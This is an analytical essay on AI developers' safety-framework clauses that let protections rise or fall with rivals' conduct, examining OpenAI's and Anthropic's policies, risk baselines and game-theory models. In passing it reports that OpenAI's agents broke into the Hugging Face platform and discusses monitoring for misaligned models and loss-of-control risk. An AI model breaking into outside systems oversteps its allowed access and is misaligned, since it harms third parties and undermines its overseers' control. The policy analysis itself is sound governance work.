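# Which AI safeguards should stay fixed when competitors drop theirs

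## What a competitor-conditional safety clause does

A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in an AI company's safety policy that makes the company's protections depend on what its rivals do. The company may reserve the right to lower a protection if a rival releases a dangerous model without it, or it may promise to raise its protections if rivals raise theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written such clauses.

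The clause is part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years.

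### From a dangerous capability to a required safeguard

A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and has two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model is High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known weapon. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a way of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent.

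Before a release, OpenAI tests the model with its safety refusals mostly switched off, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the committee then judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model that reaches the High threshold must have its safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

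The Critical level stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also rewriting the framework, so the 2025 text may soon be replaced.

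Weight security is one of three groups of safeguards that matter here. It protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's other protections. Anthropic's precautions against opportunistic thieves, for example, include central control over outside applications and software updates.

Misuse safeguards stop users from getting a model's help in causing a catastrophe. The typical one is a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks requests such as one for help making a nerve agent.

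Internal-use controls limit and monitor how a developer uses its own models, including before public release. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

A single threshold doesn't always require all three kinds of safeguard. At its High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that speeds up AI research. For biology and chemistry, it requires security controls and misuse safeguards. For cybersecurity, it requires both of these and, if the company uses the model internally on a large scale, safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

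### Why a developer would look at its rivals

Safeguards take money, staff and computing power, and a rival that skips them saves all of it. OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This can create a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Two developers may both prefer a world where both protect their models to one where neither does, yet each gains an advantage by being the only one that doesn't.

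Anthropic's version of the argument is about safety as well as market share. If one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence what happens. The result could be a more dangerous world than if the careful one had kept going. Anthropic grants that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends heavily on the premise that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than behind it, which a company at the front has an obvious interest in believing.

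Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but argue that a company that believes in it should push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to oversee every relevant developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards. In the meantime, a developer can adopt a competitor-conditional clause on its own. The clause protects the developer from being the only careful one, and may also discourage rivals from dropping their safeguards if they believe the developer would use it.

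### The parts of a clause

A competitor-conditional safety clause might say, "If a rival releases a model above this threshold without comparable safeguards, we may lower our own safeguards for the same capability, once we have said so publicly, but never below a stated level." This clause has a trigger (the rival's release), a scope (the same capability), a condition (the public statement) and a floor (the stated level). Real clauses differ on each.

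The trigger is the rival behaviour that activates the clause. Williams and Freund trace how the wording of Anthropic's trigger changed. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to bring on a global catastrophe. In the second version, it was enough that another developer would pass, or was on track to imminently pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A trigger also needs a standard of proof, since developers see little of each other's safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies only after the company has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, but OpenAI itself decides which safeguards count as "comparable".

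A clause's scope determines which safeguards may change. OpenAI limits any adjustment to the capability area in which the rival fell short, so another company's lax biological safeguards would not let OpenAI loosen its cybersecurity safeguards. A developer could also limit scope by type of safeguard, for example by allowing changes to its misuse safeguards but not to its weight security. The safeguards a developer promises to keep whatever rivals do are its fixed core, and those above the core, which may change with rivals' conduct, are the conditional layer.

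Conditions are what the developer must do or establish before it acts, such as announcing the change or judging that the change adds little to the overall danger. Anthropic's earlier clause came with a promise to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An outsider can tell whether a company made an announcement more easily than whether it assessed the danger honestly.

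The floor is the lowest level to which the safeguards may fall, and it can be absolute or relative. An absolute floor does not depend on any rival, while a relative floor requires only that the developer stay more protective than the rival. For example, on an invented scale of protection from 0 to 10, a careful developer and its rival might both start at 8. If the rival drops to 3, a relative floor lets the developer drop to 4, and if the rival then drops to 1, the developer can drop to 2. An absolute floor of 6 would stay at 6. OpenAI's floor is relative. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, which is an absolute floor.

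### Going down with rivals, or up with them

The imagined clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when competitors drop theirs. Anthropic has moved to the opposite design. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic's earlier policy started from a high level of planned protection, which the company could lower if competitors did not match it. Since February 2026, the policy has started from a lower level, and the company commits to the stronger protections only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too.

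With perfect information, both designs could give high protection if rivals protect and lower protection if they don't. They differ when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the older design, which has a clause for lowering safeguards, the developer keeps them high until it has confirmed that a rival has failed to protect. Under the newer design, which has a clause for raising safeguards, the developer stays at its lower level until it has strong evidence of a rival's good conduct, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

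The newer design still has some merit. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic's existing protections stayed in place, and that the old commitments had always been conditional because of a footnote that many readers seem to have missed. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

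### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether a developer may relax its safeguards often depends on whether it counts absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from the developer's models, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the harm its models add, given the models others have already released.

Absolute and marginal risk can differ widely. Suppose that one developer's unguarded model, alone on the market, would bring a 4% chance of catastrophe over some period (the figures are invented). A second developer releases an equally capable unguarded model. Most of the people who would misuse it could already misuse the first, so the total risk rises only to 4.5%. The second developer's absolute risk is 4%, but its marginal risk is half a percentage point.

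Marginal risk is the natural measure for a developer asking what its own decision changes. But the first developer can run the same calculation with the second one's model as the background and also get half a point. Together, the two calculations account for one point out of 4.5. Neither developer counts the remaining 3.5, though they would disappear if both put safeguards in place.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is a weakness in this definition, because a rival's risk is unavoidable only if the developer can do nothing to influence the rival. Williams and Freund add that an escape clause rewards a company for arguing that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Anthropic's present rules partly address this problem. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk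 even where its marginal contribution may be limited, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on marginal risk.

### How one developer's protection combines with others'

The marginal risk a developer adds by relaxing its safeguards depends on how its protection combines with everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways contributions can combine in his 1983 work on public goods, which are benefits that many people share whether or not they paid for them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three ways with the wall of a besieged city.

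In some cases the weakest contribution counts, as with Varian's city wall, which is only as good as its lowest point. In others all the contributions add up, as when several people push a stalled car. Sometimes only the best one counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

If a rival has just dropped from 8 to 3 on the invented scale used earlier, the three cases have very different implications for the developer.

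| How protection combines | Both at 8 | Rival drops to 3 | Developer follows to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest counts | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All add up | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| The best counts | 8 | 8 | 3 |

If safety depends on the least careful developer, the rival's drop has already done the damage, and a developer that drops the same safeguard does no further harm. If safety depends on every developer's combined efforts, following the rival does as much harm again as the rival's drop did. If safety depends on the most careful developer, the rival's drop did no harm, and all the harm comes from the developer's own drop.

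Varian also works out how self-interested people respond to one another when each weighs the benefit of a reliable system against the effort it takes. When reliability depends on the lowest effort (the weakest-link case), each person will match a partner who does less and sees no point in doing more. When it depends on the sum of their efforts, one person does more to make up the shortfall if the other does less. So the protection itself gives a reason to do less because a rival does only in the weakest-link case. In the other cases the reason has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from losing ground in the race, which Varian's model doesn't include.

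*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people moved in turn. The results match the theory's prediction that people leave the work to others least when the weakest contribution determines the outcome and most when the best one does. Neither this paper nor Varian's work is about AI companies, and Varian notes that many real systems mix the three cases. A single safeguard may well combine with other developers' safeguards in one way against a lone criminal and in another against a hostile state.

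### Three positions

On the strictest view, a developer should keep every safeguard that the dangers of its own models require, whatever its rivals do. On a more permissive view, close to OpenAI's clause, the developer may adjust any safeguard after a rival drops its own, provided it does so openly, adds little to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. An intermediate proposal splits the safeguards into a fixed core that the developer always keeps and a conditional layer that it may relax or strengthen as its rivals' conduct changes.

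## The case for keeping every safeguard whatever rivals do

On the strictest view, a developer may change a safeguard because it has found a better one, or because it misjudged its own model, but not because a rival has dropped the same safeguard.

### Who holds this view

More people have criticised loosening safeguards when rivals do than have fully defended keeping every one. Many of the criticisms date from April 2025, when OpenAI published a revised framework with a clause allowing such changes. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and accused the companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the massive risks. He condemned the race as a whole and didn't discuss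 the clause's terms. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, addressed the clause directly, saying the company was signalling that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote at the time that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was objecting to a different change, though, which dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). He was happy with the update overall.

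The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the framework in 2025, took a middle position. He accepted that one company's recklessness can change what another's precautions achieve, and he thought the clause could create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counts as dangerous. He liked that OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, and wanted it to name the rival too. But he thought the clause was easy to use as an excuse, especially when the rival's models were well behind. He did not think recklessness at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek would make recklessness at OpenAI a good idea, and he suspected that keeping the precautions would be in OpenAI's own interest.

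The strict view therefore has to draw on arguments from people who don't all hold it.

### Responsibility for one's own model

If a developer's model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the developer has contributed to the attack, and it seems a poor defence that a competitor's model would have helped too. The defence can look plausible because of a legal test for causation described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Under that test, a model caused the harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. If two unguarded models would each have been enough, neither counts as a cause, and both developers escape responsibility. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they have generally not let both fire-setters off.

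This argument depends on holding developers responsible for the harm their products do, even if it would have happened anyway. People don't apply that rule in every case. If a chatbot explains which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, it repeats information found in any encyclopedia, and few people would blame its developer for a poisoning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours counting only the added risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control.

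Anyone who defends keeping every safeguard has to explain why a rival's unguarded model should not be treated as a fixed part of the background, like an encyclopedia. One answer is that the rival can still restore its safeguards, and a developer that treats their removal as permanent makes that less likely. This answer is weaker if the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

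Even where the argument succeeds, it mostly shows who is to blame. A developer could keep every safeguard and be blameless without making the world any safer.

### Two unguarded models instead of one

A better reason to keep a safeguard would be that dropping it adds risk even after a rival has dropped theirs. In the earlier invented example, a second unguarded model raised the chance of catastrophe only from 4% to 4.5%. If the two models' risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, so the second model would add 3.84 percentage points.

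There are several reasons to expect more than the half-point. An attacker who gets stuck with one model could finish with the other if the two have different strengths. Some people may have access to only one of them. The rival may also repair its safeguards or withdraw its model, leaving the second developer's model as the only unguarded one.

The argument for keeping every safeguard is weak where one unprotected model already gives attackers all they need. If anyone can download that model, and it's at least as capable as a second one, leaving the second unprotected helps attackers very little. The argument is stronger when the danger comes from the AI system itself. If a rival stops monitoring its models, another developer's unmonitored model is no less likely to cause a disaster, so those risks are closer to independent.

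OpenAI's clause partly allows for this, because the company may lower a safeguard only if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If two unguarded models are clearly worse than one, applying the clause honestly would rule out the change. The disagreement is then more about whether to trust the company's judgement than about the principle.

### The company as judge of its own trigger

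OpenAI applies every test in its clause itself, and it gains commercially if it decides that it can relax its safeguards. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) report that the chief executive, or a designee, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations, and can act without consulting it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues doubt that this is a robust check, partly because the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

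Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had judged fairly. Even inside OpenAI, the details of safety procedures were very siloed, according to a former employee who told the publication Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". A rival's safeguards are even harder to see. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes having to make safety choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

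Given that admission, OpenAI will rarely be able to use the clause if it takes the requirement of rigorous confirmation seriously, so frequent use would probably mean that it doesn't. This is less of a problem for misuse safeguards, since anyone with access to a released model can test what it refuses, but nobody can test a rival's weight security that way.

Still, the objection is to self-judgement, which the strict view also relies on, because a developer with no clause at all still decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calls OpenAI's clause an escape hatch, but most of its criticism concerns the thresholds. It notes that AI self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the published safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Risk thresholds for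 frontier AI* points out that setting limits in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a risk was acceptable, but gives it more reason to produce a low estimate in the first place.

The LessWrong post proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Such a body could also decide whether a rival had met the trigger. Mowshowitz similarly suggested that a trusted third party check that the company's safeguards really did go further than its rival's. A clause with an outside judge would meet most of this objection and still allow a developer to relax its safeguards. The objection shows that a clause adds two judgements, about the rival's conduct and about the added risk, to the one that every developer already makes about its own model.

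### Letting the least careful developer set the standard

When developers measure themselves against one another, one company's lapse can lower the baseline for the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and found several that make such comparisons. Google DeepMind judges dangerous capabilities relative to "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Anthropic's earlier clause did the same.

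*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about companies also counting the risk they expect from competitors' future systems. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The result could be the one *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and none improves its position in the race.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival may not stop safeguards from falling if developers misjudge each other's protection. With perfect information, it would stop the fall just above the least careful developer's level. But suppose two developers both start at 8 on the invented 0-to-10 scale. Each allows itself to drop to one point above the other, and each underestimates the other's protection by two points. The first developer mistakes the second's 8 for a 6 and drops to 7. The second mistakes that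 7 for a 5 and drops to 6. The first mistakes that 6 for a 4 and drops to 5. The two can continue this way almost to the bottom, with each always believing it is the more careful one.

This happens only if the errors are consistently pessimistic and both developers relax their safeguards whenever they think the clause permits it. The clause doesn't oblige them to. Public announcements at every step would also give everyone, including the developers, a chance to notice the mistake.

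Removing the clause might not stop developers from dropping safeguards, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race game based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players weren't running companies, so the result is only suggestive. But if developers behave similarly, they would still be tempted to drop safeguards without the clause's permission.

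### A commitment with a price

Marcus's remark about promises not "carved in stone" points to a drawback of OpenAI's clause even if the company never uses it. By publishing the conditions under which it would relax its safeguards, a company tells its rivals that it can be induced to do so, and roughly what that would take.

A clause that lets a developer drop safeguards when rivals do can either deter rivals from cutting corners or encourage them to, depending on what they want. It threatens the advantage of a rival that hopes to be the only one cutting corners. But a rival that wants everyone to spend less on safety can bring this about by going first. The case for keeping every safeguard holds only if the second kind of rival is common, or if the clause does more harm by weakening the trust of employees, regulators and the public than good by discouraging the first kind.

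Candour also has some value. Since companies can rewrite their own frameworks, a promise presented as unconditional may have unpublished conditions under which the company would drop it. Mowshowitz was unhappy with how little the framework committed OpenAI to, but he gave the company credit for being clear about it.

OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence on Marcus's claim that competition governs its decisions. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. But the pause followed a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may have been reacting to its own failures more than keeping a promise under pressure.

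### The danger of stopping alone

The main objection to the strict view is that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its promise to pause alone. Stelling and colleagues cite a related point from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

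Rivals do affect the pace of releases. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases (Fortune, 2025).

The reply is mostly about pausing, however, and a developer that already has a working safeguard can keep it without pausing, though at some disadvantage. OpenAI's extra monitoring, for example, slows the company down without stopping it. The strict view requires a halt only when a developer can't build the required safeguard, and the reply is strongest in that case.

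The reply also sets no limit on risk, since almost any risk can look acceptable if the alternative is a reckless rival winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

Whether a lone pause is futile may depend on how dangerous rivals think the race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, presumably because the disaster would hurt the winner too. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So a lone pause is most likely to be futile when rivals believe the danger is small or can't see what the others are doing.

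### Accepting the loss

A developer can accept all of this and still refuse to relax its safeguards. Altman and Brockman come close to that position on one danger. In the proposal that People Matters describes, they write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Their company has a conditional clause, but this commitment is unconditional. However, it appears in a blog post and is not a rule in a safety framework.

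Losing the race rather than dropping safeguards against loss of control makes sense even on fairly selfish grounds, because a developer gains little by winning with a system nobody can control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in Fortune's report, noting that the chief executives in the race themselves put a significant probability on the winner causing human extinction.

It's harder to justify keeping safeguards against misuse whatever rivals do. If a careful developer falls behind and careless ones take its place, its shareholders lose money, but the public may also face more danger, which it never agreed to accept. A defender of the strict view can answer that relaxing a safeguard that still works exposes people to danger now, while the benefit of staying ahead depends on a long chain of predictions by a company that profits from believing them.

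## The case for letting any safeguard adjust within limits

A developer could also let any safeguard be relaxed, but only under strict conditions. If the conditions are good, they protect every safeguard that still works. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to this approach, but OpenAI explains its reasons in only a few sentences, so anyone defending it has to supply much of the argument.

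### Paying for protection that no longer protects

OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly guarded system could make severe harm more likely and reduce how much of it OpenAI's own protections can prevent. A safeguard is worth having because of the harm it prevents. If a rival's conduct means the safeguard no longer prevents any harm, it has drawbacks and no benefit.

Safeguards can be a heavy burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its research security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had to move safety and alignment research, along with other work, to more secure systems. These safeguards weren't useless, but they suggest that a useless one of the same kind would impose a similar burden, including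 lost safety research.

Safeguards also burden legitimate users. The cybersecurity skills that help attackers also help people protect vulnerable systems, so if attackers already have a rival's unguarded model, blocking cybersecurity requests mostly hinders defenders.

This leads to an argument against naming specific safeguards that can never be relaxed. Suppose a developer promises never to relax its weight security, and a rival then drops its own. If the developer's weight security still reduces risk, a rule against increasing overall risk already forbids relaxing it, so the promise is redundant. If it no longer reduces risk, the promise wastes the developer's resources.

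Lists of exempt safeguards can also go out of date. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI didn't monitor all the training runs in which its models used tools. By August 2026 it required monitoring for every such run on its more capable models. A list based on its earlier practice would have left this safeguard out. But a developer can add to a list, and a broad entry such as "monitoring of internal use" would stay current longer than one that names a specific technique.

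A weak point in the argument against naming safeguards is its assumption that the developer can tell whether a safeguard still works. If the developer is likely to misapply the rule against increasing risk, or to talk itself into the convenient answer, a named exemption is not redundant, because it protects against that error. How much this protection matters depends on how tightly the conditions constrain the developer.

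### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another developer might "develop or release" a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has "committed to". A rival could therefore trigger the clause with a system it uses only internally, although OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. The clause also compares a rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has promised, not those it has put in place, so OpenAI could point to a rival's shortfall even if it were behind on its own promises.

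Goldman and Kahn took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The wording allows that reading. OpenAI requires a halt to further development of a Critical-level model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause covers Critical systems, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether adjusting "the level of safeguards" could include ending the halt early.

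OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who must check it. The requirement does rule out acting on a forecast, which the footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed until February 2026.

Any adjustment must stay "in that capability area", which can protect safeguards that several areas share. OpenAI requires the same High security controls in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, and a single set of model weights can't have a different level of security for each. If OpenAI's model is High in biology and cybersecurity, and a rival falls short only in cybersecurity, the biology rules still require the controls. Only the biology rules would require a classifier that screens questions about pathogens, so no other area's rules would keep it in place. But a rival that neglects weight security probably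 neglects it for the whole model, so the area limit helps most when the rival's model is dangerous in fewer areas than OpenAI's.

OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition provides most of the protection, because it applies to every safeguard and directly tests whether relaxing one would make people less safe. But OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully", and because its definition of severe harm covers only the largest disasters, a change that made smaller disasters more likely could pass.

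OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment. The announcement suggests it would do so before the change, but the framework sets no timing. Neither document commits OpenAI to naming the safeguard or, as Mowshowitz wanted, the rival.

Finally, to avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. This relative floor assumes that people can rank two companies' safeguards on one scale. If a rival has strong weight security and weak classifiers, and OpenAI has the reverse, it isn't obvious which company is more protective. OpenAI could compare safeguards one by one, but it doesn't promise to.

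Measuring the floor is harder still if the starting point is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Under the framework, OpenAI does choose a test for each safeguard it identifies and a threshold the safeguard must meet, such as how much effort a hired attacker needs to get past a model's refusals. But the company sets those thresholds for each release, so outsiders can't use the framework alone to work out how far a safeguard has weakened.

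### A quieter route in section 4.2

The framework has a second way for rivals' conduct to affect OpenAI's safeguards, with fewer conditions. Under Section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk by considering factors that include the model's capability, the threats, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments".

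Suppose OpenAI has a classifier that blocks most dangerous biology requests but misses some. If no other company has a comparable model, the group might find the remaining risk too high. If a rival's unguarded model is already available, the group might decide that the requests the classifier misses add little risk, and approve the release. OpenAI would not have lowered any requirement, so the conditions in section 4.3 wouldn't apply.

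| | Changing the requirement (4.3) | Judging whether safeguards are sufficient (4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the rival | Rigorous confirmation | A review of other deployments and any public evidence of their safeguards |
| Test | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Public notice | Acknowledgement of the adjustment | General reporting on major releases |
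| Floor relative to the rival | More protective than the rival | None |

Section 4.2 is defensible because it would be odd for a risk assessment to ignore the other models that attackers can use. Considering them could also make the group stricter, for instance if attackers could combine a rival's model with OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the baseline should make the decision stricter or looser.

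The public also has some protection. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise some of this. If a rival's model tipped the decision, the published report should include that. But readers would have to find it in a longer report, whereas section 4.3 requires OpenAI to announce that it is making an exception.

### What OpenAI leaves open

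OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the clause covers weight security. Section 4.3 allows changes to "safeguards". The framework lists safeguards and security controls separately in several places, which suggests that the clause doesn't cover security. In section 4.4, however, OpenAI uses "safeguards" to cover both "safety and security controls". If the clause excludes security controls, OpenAI already has a fixed core that it never announced. Otherwise it has none.

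Internal-use controls are more clearly adjustable. OpenAI counts monitoring AI agents and limiting their internet access as safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The clause would let OpenAI adjust its own requirements before large-scale internal use of a High cybersecurity model, provided it judged that the overall risk didn't meaningfully rise.

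The clause also refers to "the other AI developer", in the singular. If one rival drops its safeguards, OpenAI moves down to just above it, and a second rival then goes lower, OpenAI could apply the clause again with the second rival as its reference point. The relative floor wouldn't tie OpenAI to the first rival, to the industry average or to its own starting level. If the reference rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, and only the condition on overall risk would limit how far OpenAI could lower its own.

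The clause also has no end date. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore a safeguard if the rival repairs its own, although it plans to review the whole framework at least once a year.

OpenAI could fix most of these gaps without exempting any safeguard by name. It could list what the clause covers and give each adjustment an expiry date. It could also cap the total adjustment, but if that cap held regardless of what rivals did, it would set an absolute floor, and the approach would start to resemble a fixed core.

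### Has the rewritten framework kept the clause?

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. That rewrite could change all of this, but OpenAI published no new wording and didn't mention the competitor clause.

The 2025 framework anticipated an update before any model reached the Critical level. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify" its new training practices. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from training to internal use to public release. This review changes OpenAI's practice but doesn't settle what happens when a rival does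 less. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, the 2025 clause remains the standard for judging it.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, may limit the clause. It has no competitor clause. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't release it without further protections. The framework also counts smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If relaxing a safeguard raised the likelihood of an attack that kills 200 people, the Preparedness Framework's condition on severe harm might not cover the change, but the governance framework should.

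This could work as an absolute floor, though OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable. It also uses market analyses and lessons from other deployed models in its assessments, so rivals' conduct may still influence the result. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the governance document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore operates under both documents and hasn't explained which would prevail if the clause allowed something the governance document ruled out.

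### Which baseline?

The condition on overall risk is about whether relaxing a safeguard would increase the danger, which depends on what the developer compares it with. In the invented example used earlier, one unguarded model brings a 4% chance of catastrophe, two bring 4.5%, and the risk disappears if both developers protect their models. After a rival drops its safeguards, a developer has at least three ways to measure the effect of doing the same.

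| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Risk if the developer relaxes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's model stays unguarded | 4% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| The rival restores its safeguards | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| Neither developer ever dropped its safeguards | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5 points |

A defender of OpenAI's approach can reasonably reject the baseline in which neither developer ever dropped its safeguards, because using it holds the developer responsible for the rival's decision as well as its own. Even if the developer's change added no danger, the measured increase would be 4 points, so nobody could ever use the clause.

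Choosing between the other two is harder because it requires forecasting what the rival will do. If there is a 10% chance that the rival restores its safeguards, the expected increase is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.85 points. If the chance is 50%, it is 2.25 points. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards therefore has an incentive to believe that the rival won't change course. The forecast is easy if the rival has published its model's weights, but much harder if the rival could add a classifier next month.

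The baseline can also move as more companies follow. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards one after another, each adding 0.4 percentage points of risk, and each considers an increase below 0.5 points too small to matter. If each developer measures from the risk level at the time it acts, all five pass the test, and together they raise the risk from 4% to 6%. If they all measured from the moment the first rival dropped its safeguards, the second to follow would count an increase of 0.8 points and could not relax its safeguards. That would limit the total increase but reward whichever developer relaxed first.

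OpenAI already uses fixed baselines elsewhere in the framework. It judges whether a model helps novices make biological weapons by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and it measures AI self-improvement against its researchers' work in 2024. A rival's release can change only how much protection OpenAI thinks the danger requires, not how dangerous OpenAI's model seems by either measure. The High threshold for cybersecurity is less firmly fixed, because it depends partly on whether a model removes "existing" bottlenecks to attacks, without specifying a date. Under a literal reading, OpenAI's model might not qualify if a rival's model had already removed them.

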